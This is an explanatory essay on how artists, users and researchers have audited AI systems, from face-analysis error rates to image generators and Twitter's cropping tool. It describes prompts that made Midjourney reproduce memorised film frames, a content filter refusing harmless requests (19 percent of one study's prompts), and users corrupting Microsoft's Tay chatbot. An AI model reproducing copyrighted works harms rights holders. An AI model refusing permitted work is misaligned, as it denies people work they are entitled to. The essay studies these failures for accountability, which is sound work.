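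The display harmed the women in ways that removing a picture from the wall could not undo. Visitors and press photographers took pictures of it, and these spread through social media, news sites and videos. Getty Images offered one for sale that clearly showed the face of a woman who by then had a public career. She was "shocked and dismayed" when Lyons told her. Lyons spent several days emailing and phoning to get that one photograph taken down.

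Lyons helped make JAFFE, so he is not a neutral critic, but the basic facts about consent are clear. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), Lyons also complains that Crawford and Paglen's essay misrepresents the dataset. They wrote that its purpose was to help machines recognise emotions, but Lyons and colleagues had made it to compare a mathematical model of vision with human perception. Other researchers later adopted it as training data.

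The journal AI & Society, which had reprinted the essay, eventually accepted part of this. Crawford and Paglen's *Correction to: Excavating AI* (2021) records that the editor-in-chief removed a figure over "copyright and consent concerns", along with the sentence about JAFFE's purpose.

However, Lyons's own figures support the artists' broader doubt about reading emotions from faces. In a later study, 82 percent of Japanese participants saw anger in one of the JAFFE poses, but only 34 percent of Americans did. When the volunteers posed fear, observers rated fear as the strongest expression in just a quarter of the pictures. Crawford and Paglen could have made a better case against emotion recognition by citing these results than by showing the women's faces.

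The app raised fewer problems of consent, because visitors chose which pictures to upload and its page said that the app would not store them. Visitors could still upload a picture of somebody else, as the man who tried Biden and Yang did. Politicians at least expect strangers to examine their faces, and Buolamwini relied on this when she collected more than a thousand of their portraits.

### From a mirror to a measurement

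In her first year at the MIT Media Lab, Buolamwini took a course in which students built objects inspired by science fiction. On 6 October 2015, she proposed her project, a mirror that would lay an animal or an inspiring quotation over the viewer's reflection. *Aspire Mirror* lists the main parts: a half-silvered mirror in front of a monitor, a webcam, and ready-made software for detecting and tracking faces.

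In the Google Arts & Culture essay *Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini recalls working on a mirror whose software kept losing her face. As a last resort, she put on a white Halloween mask, and the mirror worked, turning her reflection into a lion. When she took the mask off, the software could no longer find her face. The mirror worked almost at once for lighter-skinned colleagues.

Like *CV Dazzle*, the mask served as a small controlled test. It could not show why the software failed, because a mask changes the shape and contrast of a face as well as its colour. UpBeat Walls, a project by a team including Buolamwini, gave better evidence. It used the same software to let people paint on a wall by moving their faces, and darker-skinned people struggled to use it while lighter-skinned people had no trouble.

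Buolamwini came to see the problem as urgent in 2016, when researchers at Georgetown Law reported that police could search networks containing the faces of more than 117 million American adults. She described the mask in a TED talk that year. She expected people to check her claims, so she then ran her profile picture from the talk through several companies' products. Most did not detect a face, and those that did labelled her male.

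That second error became the subject of her master's research. She needed new portraits to measure it, because about 80 percent or more of the people in the existing test sets had lighter skin. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) describes a new set of portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The researchers chose countries with many women in parliament and used official photographs that government websites had published under permissive licences. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves.

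In April and May 2017 they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed whether a face was male or female. These are the percentages of faces in each group that the products got wrong:

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
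| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

IBM's product misclassified roughly 94 of the about 270 darker-skinned women in the set, but only one of the about 385 lighter-skinned men. Chance can't explain a difference that large. A company could have hidden it by publishing only the overall accuracy, which ranged from 87.9 to 93.7 percent.

The Face++ results suggest that skin colour was not the whole explanation, because the product did about equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men. A program that tended to label darker faces "male" when its confidence was low would get nearly all the darker-skinned men right and many of the darker-skinned women wrong, as Face++ did. Buolamwini and Gebru could not investigate this fully, because Face++ and Microsoft returned labels without confidence scores.

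Photograph quality was another possible explanation for the difference in error rates, because nearly all the darker-skinned politicians were African, nearly all the lighter-skinned ones were European, and the European photographs tended to be sharper. The researchers repeated the analysis on only the 437 South Africans, whose parliament took good, consistent photographs of everyone. All three products still had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women, who accounted for all of Microsoft's errors in this group. This largely rules out photograph quality as the cause, although the group included only about 27 lighter-skinned women.

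Gender Shades tested how accurately products guessed a person's sex. The work had started with a failure at a different task, when the mirror did not detect a face. Police searches involve a third task, matching a face to an identity, which the ACLU tested by comparing members of Congress with mugshots. A product can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. Buolamwini and Gebru were clear about this and called for separate studies of detection and identification, but people often cite their figures as error rates for face recognition in general.

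Buolamwini used the formal audit alongside the art, not as a replacement for it. Her doctoral thesis, *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits* (2022), discusses the strengths and risks of both kinds of audit for people who want to combine "performance metrics and performance arts". The mask gave her a question and a story that an audience could remember, while the audit of 1,270 portraits produced a result that companies could reproduce.

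### Where the error rates stand now

Buolamwini sent her results to the three companies. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested whether naming the companies had made a difference. They ran the same portraits through newer versions of the three products, and through products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The named companies had reduced their overall error rates, originally 6.3 to 12.1 percent, by between 5.72 and 8.3 percentage points. Amazon's product got 31.37 percent of darker-skinned women wrong, and Kairos's got 22.50 percent wrong.

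This is better evidence of impact than exists for ImageNet Roulette, because it includes results from before and after the audit and a comparison group, but it does not prove impact. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving, from a worse start. The named companies also knew what kind of portrait the auditors used, and could have tuned their products to it without improving them as much for other photographs.

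The rates from 2017 and 2018 are too old to describe current products. The main public source on identity matching is the US standards agency, NIST, which reported in 2019 that the accuracy of most face recognition algorithms varied between demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with results updated in March 2025, shows that the rate at which software wrongly matches two different people still varies by age, sex and race.

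NIST attributes these false matches mainly to similarities between people's faces. It finds that they occur even in pristine photographs, so better cameras alone will not eliminate them.

Face-matching systems have no single current error rate, because the user decides how similar two faces must be to count as a match. NIST compares algorithms by setting each one to produce about 3 false matches overall per 100,000 comparisons between different people, then looking at how the rate differs between groups. Even a very low rate can produce many false matches when police search a database of millions. If the rate is several times higher for one group, members of that group will face more mistaken suspicion.

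Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that average errors and the gaps between demographic groups were falling among the newest algorithms in NIST's tests of software that estimates age from a face. That is good news for people whose age a website or shop checks by camera, but these results don't show whether police software will match them to the wrong person.

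## What have artists found in generative models?

Unlike the model behind ImageNet Roulette, which labelled pictures, an image generator makes pictures from text. Its developer gathers a huge number of captioned pictures, usually from the web, and adds random noise to them. The model learns to remove the noise using the captions as a guide, and so learns which shapes, colours and textures go with which words. When a user types a prompt, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Salvaggio, in Cybernetic Forests' *Cultural Red Teaming*, describes this as categories of language steering noise reduction.

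Artists cannot open a trained model and look through the pictures it learned from, so they have searched the training data, where a developer has made it public, and have typed prompts and studied the results.

### A doctor's photographs in LAION-5B

In September 2022, a San Francisco artist who goes by Lapine searched for her own face in LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion online images and their captions. Developers had used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. She used the website Have I Been Trained, which helps artists and photographers check whether generators have trained on their work, according to PetaPixel's *Shocked Artist Finds Private Medical Photos in AI Training Data Set* (2022). A user uploads a picture, and the site searches the index for it and similar images.

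Lapine uploaded a recent photograph and got back two before-and-after pictures of her face from medical treatment in 2013. The form she had signed allowed only her doctor to use them, and only privately. The doctor died in 2018, and Lapine suspects that somebody then took the pictures from his files. In *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022), Ars Technica confirmed the find from her records. While looking for her pictures, it also found thousands of similar photographs of patients.

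Scientific American later described these as photographs of "thousands of other people", but Ars Technica had counted photographs, not people, and two of them were of Lapine. It is also unknown how many of the other patients had agreed to publication, though some probably had, since clinics often advertise with before-and-after pictures.

A match on Have I Been Trained proves that the LAION-5B index linked to a picture, and anyone could repeat the search. A particular generator may still not have learned from that picture, because developers download only part of the index. A search without a match is even weaker evidence, since companies such as OpenAI and Midjourney have not published their lists of sources. LAION, the non-profit that made the index, could be criticized in this way partly because it had been more transparent than those companies.

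Lapine had little hope of getting the pictures removed. When a friend asked on LAION's chat server, an engineer replied that LAION only stored links and that it was best to ask the website hosting the images. LAION did accept some removal requests under European privacy law, but only for pictures linked to identifying details such as a name or address, according to The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample*. Lapine's pictures had no name attached. Much of LAION's index came from Common Crawl, which copies large parts of the web and whose director said filtering the material was LAION's job, Fortune (2024) reported.

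In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, found more than 3,200 images of suspected child sexual abuse in LAION's data. According to Fortune (2023), anti-abuse researchers had until recently thought that some generators could produce such images only by combining what those models had learned from adult pornography and from harmless pictures of children.

An artist using Have I Been Trained would probably not have found the abuse images that the Stanford group found. They made up fewer than one in a million of the index's entries, so someone browsing was unlikely to see one, and deliberately looking for them is a crime in many countries. The Stanford group worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which handles such material as part of its work. But a search for abuse images would have missed Lapine's photographs, which look like any other clinical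 pictures. Lapine could recognise the problem with them because she knew what she had agreed to in writing.

LAION withdrew the index after the Stanford findings and released a cleaned version in 2024. Neither step changed models already trained on the old version. Outsiders cannot search the training data of most current commercial generators as Lapine did, because the companies keep it private.

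### Film stills from Midjourney

Reid Southen, a visual artist who has worked on films including *The Matrix Resurrections*, tested a generator whose training data he could not see. On 21 December 2023 Midjourney released an early version of its V6 model, and someone sent Southen a picture of the Joker it had made. In Plunkett's *Disney's Big AI Lawsuit Includes Some Very Damning Images*, Southen recalls laying the picture over a frame from the 2019 film and finding the two almost identical.

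Southen opened an account and began with prompts that named films, which returned near-copies of well-known shots. Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, soon joined him. They then took clues out of the prompts to see how little the model needed. Marcus and Southen, in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (January 2024), report finding hundreds of examples of recognisable characters in two weeks. These are some of the prompts, without the technical settings:

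| Prompt | What appeared |
|---|---|
| "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" | The Minions |
| "black armor with light sword, movie screencap" | Darth Vader and the Mandalorian |
| "animated toys" | Characters from *Toy Story* |
| "popular movie screencap" | Iron Man |
| "screencap" | Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa from *Frozen* |

Some of these prompts are more specific than they seem. A "light sword" is essentially a lightsaber, and a human illustrator given that request would probably think of *Star Wars* too. The results for "screencap" are much harder to explain this way, because the word names no film, character or actor.

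A near-copy of a film frame is stronger evidence of copying than a recognisable character. Midjourney could have learned what Darth Vader looks like from thousands of different pictures, including fan art, but a match with the composition of one shot suggests that the model had memorised that shot. Southen thinks the worst cases are *Dune* and the video game *The Last of Us 2*, because the prompts returned almost the same picture every time, whereas a generator normally varies its results.

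Marcus and Southen call similar findings about text "existence proofs", and the term also suits their own work. The pictures prove that Midjourney could copy, but calculating how often it did so would require knowing how many prompts produced nothing familiar. They found the same behaviour in OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and Marcus reports that Avram Piltch, a journalist at Tom's Hardware, soon replicated the gist of the results.

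Earlier academic work had made copying look rare. Researchers had extracted training pictures from image generators, but an article from United Nations University calls the amount statistically insignificant. It also notes that they had needed a lot of time and advantages such as knowing some of the captions or having access to the training data. Southen, by contrast, needed only a subscription and some late nights of work. The results are compatible because he tested a different model, judged likeness by eye, and looked for famous films, whose images probably appeared many times in the training data.

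Midjourney banned Southen within 12 hours of his first posts. He opened more accounts to finish the work, and the company banned those too, three in all, without refunds. According to Marcus, it also wiped Southen's history, which made the results he had already posted publicly more important as a record. Midjourney then changed its terms of service to threaten users who tried to violate copyright with legal action or a permanent ban. Marcus and Southen believe the company wanted to suppress their findings. Midjourney gave Southen no reason, and it may have seen him as a customer deliberately producing copies, but a tester has to produce copies to show that copying is possible.

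### From an artist's prompts to a court case

On 11 June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, the first case by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) reproduces nine sets of results and their prompts from Marcus and Southen's article.

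Southen had hoped that Disney would notice the work, but told Plunkett he never knew whether it did. The complaint shows that it did. The studios might have sued Midjourney anyway, since they also collected many examples themselves, mostly by searching its public gallery for their characters' names. Southen's prompts added evidence those examples lacked, by showing that the characters appeared even when nobody had asked for them.

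Pictures like these also matter to Midjourney's legal defence, which is that training on copyrighted pictures is fair use, an exception in American copyright law. In cases about text, judges have accepted that training can be fair use when the model's output does not resemble the works it was trained on. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* suggests that the studios' focus on output may weaken that defence, though it raises other questions about fair use.

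The court joined the case with a similar suit by Warner Bros. and set a mediation deadline of 19 August 2026, according to the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, but the case was still undecided that autumn. On 29 September a magistrate judge approved a procedure for handing over training data, as PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports. Midjourney must copy all the images and videos it used for versions 4 to 8 of its image model and for its video model into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. Someone must also declare under penalty of perjury that the company has left nothing out.

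This will let the studios do for Midjourney roughly what Lapine did for LAION-5B, with a complete copy of the data and a sworn witness. The public will not get the same access. Midjourney had separately asked the court to throw out the claim that it is liable for contributing to its users' infringement, and that request was also pending. The studios oppose it, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. In 2025 the two sides proposed timetables that ran well into 2027, Graphic Policy (2025) reported. Artists have their own class action against Midjourney, Stability AI and others, and its main hearing is now due on 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

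In July 2026 Midjourney asked the court to make the studios hand over every prompt they had tried on its service, with the results, and not only those that produced allegedly infringing pictures. *Midjourney* (Sizov, 2026), an article for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, describes the request as part of a wider dispute over the studios' own use of AI, which *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) also covers. A full list of prompts would show how hard the studios had to try to get those pictures, which is also missing from Southen's results, but it would not excuse the copies that did appear.

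The studios allege that V7, a later version than the one Southen tested, could still reproduce their characters when it was released in April 2025. Mashable's *‘A bottomless pit of plagiarism’* reports that journalists tested the leading image generators around the time of the suit, and that every one produced a recognisable Disney character with little or no resistance. Neither test covers version 8, and a recognisable character is a weaker result than a near-copied frame. Current generators can probably still draw famous characters unless their makers block them. The "screencap" prompt may no longer work, since Marcus and Southen expected Midjourney to patch it immediately.

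The studios want Midjourney to block prompts for their characters, and they point out that it already does this for nudity and violence. But filters can block harmless requests as well as miss ones they should catch. When a friend of Marcus and Southen asked Microsoft's Bing, which used DALL-E 3, for a toilet in a sun-baked landscape, it rejected the request as unsafe.

### Thirteen artists and a nervous filter

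In *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2025) studied how such filters and other design choices affect queer artists. They gave 13 artists in the United States unlimited access to GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 for five weeks, logged their prompts, and held ten online workshops where the artists compared experiences. The group included poets, painters, a performance artist and a crochet artist. Most seemed more interested in auditing or breaking the models than in making art with them.

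DALL-E 3 refused 401 of the artists' 2,092 prompts, or 19 percent. One artist asked for a sphinx in the manner of the painter Gustave Moreau, and the filter rejected the request twice before accepting the same words. The artist suspected that the software was checking the finished picture, rather than the prompt, for bare breasts. Another artist typed "kindergarten cop", "cop" and "police" and was refused each time, but "police officer" was accepted. She then added "pig" and got a picture critical of the police.

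To check these impressions against the logs, the researchers built a statistical model of which words were linked to refusal. "Erotic", "police" and "cop" were, along with "acab", an abbreviation of an anti-police slogan. "Officer" was linked to acceptance, and "safe" had the strongest link to acceptance of any word. "Female" was linked to refusal and "male" to acceptance.

The refusal rate itself is not very informative, because one artist sent 713 of the prompts, about a third of the total. People also retried the same wording so often that 1,499 attempts came from just 325 prompts. A few often-repeated prompts could therefore have a large effect on the results, which may be why "banana", "condensed" and "milk" also appear among the words linked to refusal. The researchers state that their analysis is not a comprehensive audit of the filter. It does give some support to the artists' reports,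 because the same words came up in the logs and in the workshops.

Artists also found patterns in the pictures that the filter allowed. When two artists asked for "a queer person", they mostly got people who were young, thin and masculine and wore rainbows. A third asked for "intimacy" 24 times and got no same-sex couples. That is a small sample, and if one picture in ten showed a same-sex couple, a set of 24 would still include none about 8 percent of the time. The researchers did not store DALL-E 3's pictures, for lack of space, so others can check only the examples that the artists put on their slides.

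The artists also noticed things that a formal audit might not look for. They could not get DALL-E 3 to make a bad picture. A request for a poorly rendered catfish produced a competent one in larger brush strokes, and a request for a tornado produced an image with butterflies. A Native American artist tried to get pots in the asymmetrical style of the potter Juan Quezada, but the model kept filling the empty space with repeating patterns, even when he told it that nothing should repeat. Audits of image generators often count how many people in the pictures are women or have dark skin. That count would miss a tendency toward symmetrical, cheerful images, which affects anyone whose work calls for something else.

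The same qualities made the models useful for other tasks. Several artists used GPT-4 for job applications, and one who had struggled to get it to write erotic poetry concluded that it was "really good at work". When he used both models to invent a technology company for queer people, GPT-4 suggested that the presentation quote J. K. Rowling, who is well known for opposing transgender campaigners.

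In Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio asks why image tools censor women kissing women but not men kissing men. The question is in a list of topics that came up while artists were showing work at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. Salvaggio names no tool and reports no test, so the difference still needs to be confirmed. It fits the later evidence on "female" and "male", and one artist's complaint in the study that pictures with women in them met much more resistance. A filter that treats women's bodies as more sexual than men's would produce this pattern without any rule about gay or lesbian couples. To test this, somebody could request a kiss between two women, two men, and a woman and a man, with the same wording and perhaps 50 attempts each, and count the refusals.

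OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-4 and DALL-E 3, so the study's refusal rate and word lists are out of date, but the criticism it reported of replacing models is still relevant. Some of the artists preferred the odder pictures of earlier generators, but OpenAI had stopped supporting DALL-E 2, saying that DALL-E 3 produced higher-quality images. Withdrawing a model takes a tool away from artists and also prevents auditors from repeating a test.

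### Loab and the Infinite Backrooms

Other artists have reported odd behaviour that seemed to persist however they used a model. In 2022 Steph Maj Swanson, who later showed work alongside Salvaggio at DEF CON, published pictures of a gaunt woman called Loab. Swanson had found her with negative prompts, which steer a generator away from a description. When Swanson combined the picture with others, the woman kept reappearing, often in gruesome scenes.

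The method partly explains this persistence, because a generator given a picture of a woman tends to return a similar woman. Swanson could have tested whether Loab was unusually persistent by putting a dozen other faces through the same steps and counting how many generations each one kept appearing in. Swanson did not say which generator had made the pictures, so other people have found the result hard to replicate, and nobody knows whether it holds in current models.

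For *Infinite Backrooms* (2024), Andy Ayrey set two copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, talking to each other without a human and published the transcripts. The conversations often turned to consciousness, religion and the nature of reality. In May 2025, Anthropic described a similar pattern in its system card for Claude 4, a report on the model's tests. Conversations between two copies of the new model drifted towards gratitude, consciousness and mystical language, which the company called "spiritual bliss".

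Ayrey published conversations of this kind about a year before Anthropic described the pattern. But Ayrey used an earlier Claude model and gave it instructions that encouraged strange exploration, which could account for much of the mysticism. Anthropic's tests included conversations with very little instruction, so they are better evidence that the models tended to turn to mysticism by themselves. The themes also overlap only in part, since Ayrey's transcripts contain far more internet humour and obscenity than bliss. Anthropic has since replaced the models used in both sets of conversations, and the tendency may be stronger, weaker or absent in the current ones. Ayrey's experiment is easy to repeat on them, ideally with and without the encouraging instructions.

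## What did formal audits miss, and what can informal ones not show?

Formal audits often miss faults because the auditors don't know what to look for, or because the faults appear only once people use the system. Users, artists and activists have caught many of these faults, often by accident. But an informal audit seldom shows how common a fault is or what causes it. The two kinds of evidence can be compared for Twitter's image-cropping tool, which the company tested before release, users tested in public in 2020, and Twitter's researchers measured in 2021.

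### What product teams learned from complaints

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people on 25 teams that built machine-learning products at 10 major companies, and surveyed 267 people in similar jobs. A software engineer working on image classification said that a team has to release its model, and then "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51 percent said it was at least "very" accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release, despite running user studies. Of the respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems in their products, 80 percent suspected there were some.

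Some of these gaps came from the limits of what team members knew. One image-captioning system did well on celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified major stars from others. A developer said adding more pictures was harder than it sounded because nobody on the team knew what all these people looked like. The developer could recognise Beyoncé but not a celebrity from Taiwan. Shen and colleagues, including Holstein, describe a captioning team that spent many months on gender and racial bias, then learned after release that its system was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches.

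A more varied team would catch more of these errors, but no team can include someone from every place where people use its product. Small user studies help only a little. A researcher working on chatbots told Holstein and colleagues that the team could get only 8 or 10 participants at a time.

The interviewers sought out teams whose products had already received bad press, and those teams may have cared about fairness more than most, so other teams probably missed at least as much. The interviews also date from 2018, when many of these products did one job, such as captioning pictures or scoring essays. A company that releases a general chatbot today has to anticipate far more uses.

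Some faults develop only through use. Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to learn from conversations on Twitter. In less than 24 hours, users got it to write racist and misogynistic messages, and the company shut it down. Testers could have tried to corrupt Tay beforehand, but they would have had to anticipate how badly some Twitter users would behave.

Some companies have since asked users to help. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies who had tried this, partly to make up for what their own teams overlooked. The practitioners found it hard to draw a conclusion from users' reports. A majority vote can hide a bias, because most users may not belong to the group it affects. For example, if nine out of ten users see nothing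 wrong with calling a mosque a church, the vote will overrule the one who objects.

### Where researchers have looked

Academic auditors have concentrated on a few American companies. Of the 62 audits that Bandy reviewed, 30 examined Google, 8 Facebook, 3 Twitter, 1 LinkedIn and 1 Instagram. Bandy thinks Google's influence justifies the attention it gets, but not the neglect of the others.

*WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 audits of online platforms published up to the end of 2024. The acronym refers to societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Google Search appeared in 67 of the audits, YouTube in 31 and TikTok in 5. A hundred audits used data from the United States, and only 24 from Germany, the next most common country.

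The choice of languages was even narrower. Of the audits for which language mattered, 132 (75.4 percent) examined English, although only about half of online content is in English. German came second with 15. Five audits covered Chinese, and none covered Hindi, which has about 609 million speakers.

Auditors also tended to compare the same groups of people. Of the 46 audits that compared groups, 38 considered gender and 17 race, but only 3 considered religion. Most of these audits would therefore have missed an error like the one with the mosques.

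Urman and colleagues searched for papers in English, which could exaggerate the gap between languages, but they found no further audits of this kind when they searched in six other languages. Both reviews also leave out journalism, and neither covers the past two years.

Informal audits have a similar bias towards large American platforms. Six of the 15 everyday audits that Shen and colleagues collected concern Google products, or seven with YouTube. But two of the six involve languages that academics have mostly ignored. A computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was for people from certain countries, such as Lebanon. Other users found that the service assigned stereotyped genders to jobs when translating from Turkish, Hungarian and Persian, which do not mark gender. None of these three languages is on Urman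 and colleagues' list, though 17 of the audits they reviewed covered unspecified mixtures of languages.

Anyone who reads both languages can spot such an error at once, without a research method, but a researcher who reads only English would not think to look for it.

### Twitter's cropping tool

Twitter began using a machine-learning model in 2018 to crop pictures for the previews in its feed, according to the BBC's *Twitter finds racial bias in image-cropping AI*. The model was trained on records of people's eye movements to predict how likely people were to look at each part of a picture. The software cropped the picture around the point with the highest score.

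In September 2020 the researcher Colin Madland posted a screenshot of a Zoom call with a Black colleague, whose head Zoom's software had erased. Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who is white. Madland swapped the two sides of the picture, and the preview still showed only him. Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that the software was selecting McConnell's red tie over Obama's blue one, so the user switched the ties, and McConnell still appeared.

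Swapping the sides ruled out position as the explanation, and switching the ties ruled out the ties. Users then varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, and tried cartoon characters and dogs. But photographs of two people differ in many ways besides skin colour, and no single pair could separate the effects of all those differences.

WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* reports that Twitter replied that its own testing had found no evidence of racial or gender bias. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* described the method in October. The company had put two faces from different demographic groups into one picture, in random order, and recorded which face contained the highest score. It did this 200 times for each pair of groups.

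The company may have missed the problem because its test was too small. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so a smaller difference could easily go unnoticed. This explanation is simpler than that of Shen and colleagues, who think the company missed the problem because users later did things it had not anticipated. Many users put two faces in one picture, which is almost exactly what the company had done.

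In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), Twitter researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra ran a much larger test. They drew 10,000 random pairs of celebrity photographs for each combination of white women, white men, Black women and Black men.

| Test | Pairs of faces | Margin of error | Group favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, before the complaints | 200 for each pair of groups | About 7 points | None found |
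| A Twitter user | 92 | About 10 points | Black people |
| Yee and colleagues | 10,000 for each pair of groups | 1 point | White people and women |

The BBC reports that the tool departed from an even split by 4 percentage points in favour of white people over Black people and by 8 points in favour of women over men. So it chose the white person over the Black person about 54 times in 100. It favoured white women over Black women by 7 points, and white men over Black men by 2.

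If the true rate was 54 in 100, a test with 200 pairs would have detected the difference only about one time in five. It would have detected the larger difference between women and men about three times in five. Chance could therefore explain why Twitter missed both differences, though it is a better explanation for missing the racial one.

The users were right that the tool favoured white faces, but their screenshots made the preference look much stronger than it was. The software cropped around the highest score, so it chose the same picture every time, even if that picture scored only slightly higher. Repeated tests of McConnell against Obama therefore made a small average difference look like a preference that always held.

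The measured study's margin of 1 point covers only the random pairing of photographs. The study had only 213 photographs of white women to draw from, and a different set of celebrities could have moved the results by a few points, so the 2-point difference between white and Black men is uncertain.

The study also did not settle what caused the bias. In the 92-trial test, the user had put the faces on a plain white background, and the tool favoured Black people. With so few pairs this could be chance, but Yee and colleagues point out that it fits the idea that the tool favours faces that contrast with their background. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. When the researchers scored each photograph alone instead of beside another, the preference among men switched to Black men. They call the contrast explanation speculative, and they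 did not examine whether the eye-movement records had contributed to the bias.

Twitter began acting before it had these results. It promised in October 2020 to rely less on automatic cropping, and in May 2021 it stopped using the model to crop pictures in the feed. Yee and colleagues argue that even a tool that treated every group equally would have been a poor choice, because people should decide how their own pictures appear. The users' screenshots were enough to start that discussion. The exact percentages mattered more for judging how biased the tool had been than for choosing a remedy.

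### What one failure proves

Uploading the same picture again would have taught Madland nothing more, because the tool always cropped it the same way. Other systems fail only on some inputs, or at random. The chance of catching such a fault depends on how often it occurs and how many times someone tries.

Suppose each use of a system has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that 100 uses all go well is 0.999^100, or about 90 percent, so a tester who makes 100 trials has about a 10 percent chance of seeing the fault. That chance rises to about 63 percent with 1,000 trials, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95 percent.

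If a system fails once in every 1,000 uses and people use it a million times a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day. Users can therefore find within hours a fault that careful testers missed for months, even if the users are no better at testing.

One hundred trials without a failure are weak evidence of safety, since they are compatible with a fault in up to about 3 percent of uses. One failure in 100 trials gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate, which could plausibly be anywhere between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 18. If a user posts one failure without mentioning how many attempts it took, readers can conclude only that the rate is above zero.

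The calculation changes if a fault mostly affects one group. Suppose that group accounts for 1 percent of all uses, and the system fails in a tenth of those. The overall failure rate is still 1 in 1,000, so 100 trials by randomly chosen users would still probably miss the fault. But 30 trials by members of the group would have about a 96 percent chance of finding it, about the same as 3,000 random trials.

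This is the best argument for involving people with relevant experience. They may notice an insult that others would overlook, and they need far fewer attempts to make a system produce it. The captioning team could have discovered its error with a handful of photographs if somebody had thought to include one of a mosque.

### Why posts exaggerate a fault

People usually share surprising results and keep dull ones to themselves, so a stream of posts can be badly misleading even if every post is genuine.

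A hypothetical app labels people's photographs, as ImageNet Roulette did. Users upload 100,000 pictures, and 2 percent of the pictures get an offensive label. Half of the users who get an offensive label share the result online, compared with 1 percent of other users.

| Label | Uploads | Share who post | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
| Not offensive | 98,000 | 1% | 980 |

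Slightly more than half of the 1,980 posts show an offensive label. Someone who knew the app only from social media would think it gave offensive labels to about half of its users, but the true figure is one in 50. Correcting for this requires knowing how likely each kind of user was to post, and that information is almost never available.

Selection can also create a false difference between groups. If the app insulted two groups of equal size at the same rate, but half of the insulted people in one group posted their results and only a tenth in the other did, the first group would appear to be insulted five times as often. Selection can hide a real difference too, if a group that has learned to expect insults stops posting them.

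Selective examples could have supported the opposite conclusion about Twitter's tool. It chose the white person about 54 times in 100 and the Black person about 46 times, so a user who wanted to prove that it favoured Black people could have filled a long thread with authentic examples. Yee and colleagues mention a user who pointed out that one example is not enough to show a systematic difference. The 92-trial test was an attempt to deal with this problem.

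An informal auditor can avoid much of the bias with little effort by choosing the inputs before seeing any results, then publishing every input with its result. A thread of 50 pictures and their outcomes is less exciting than one shocking screenshot, but readers can calculate a rate from it.

Researchers face the same temptation. Bandy warns that an auditor can almost always find some measure that suggests unfairness, and a company can find one that suggests the opposite. A planned method reduces this risk only if the auditor chooses the measure in advance and reports the result whatever it is.

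### Missing baselines and wrong causes

Bandy thinks every audit should answer "compared to what?" For the cropping tool, the natural comparison was an even split between the two people. Many other systems have no obvious standard. Bandy cites a 2015 audit by Kay and colleagues that compared the proportion of women in Google's image results for various occupations with official American employment figures. It found that the images exaggerated existing stereotypes. A screenshot of the search results alone could have shown only that few women appeared in them.

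Choosing a baseline can also be a political decision. A product manager told Holstein and colleagues about a search engine that returned mostly white men for "CEO". The team tried to make the results more varied, but many users objected that this was manipulation, because they expected image search to show society as it is. By that standard, the correct proportion of women is the proportion among actual chief executives. Someone who thinks search results should not discourage girls from going into business would choose a higher proportion.

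Informal auditors often leave out details others would need to repeat the test, such as the date, the settings and the model version. For Loab, even the name of the image generator is missing. Formal audits also go out of date, and Bandy calls for more replication because companies update their systems often. Yee and colleagues published their code, so outsiders can still examine the cropping model even though Twitter has stopped using it in the feed.

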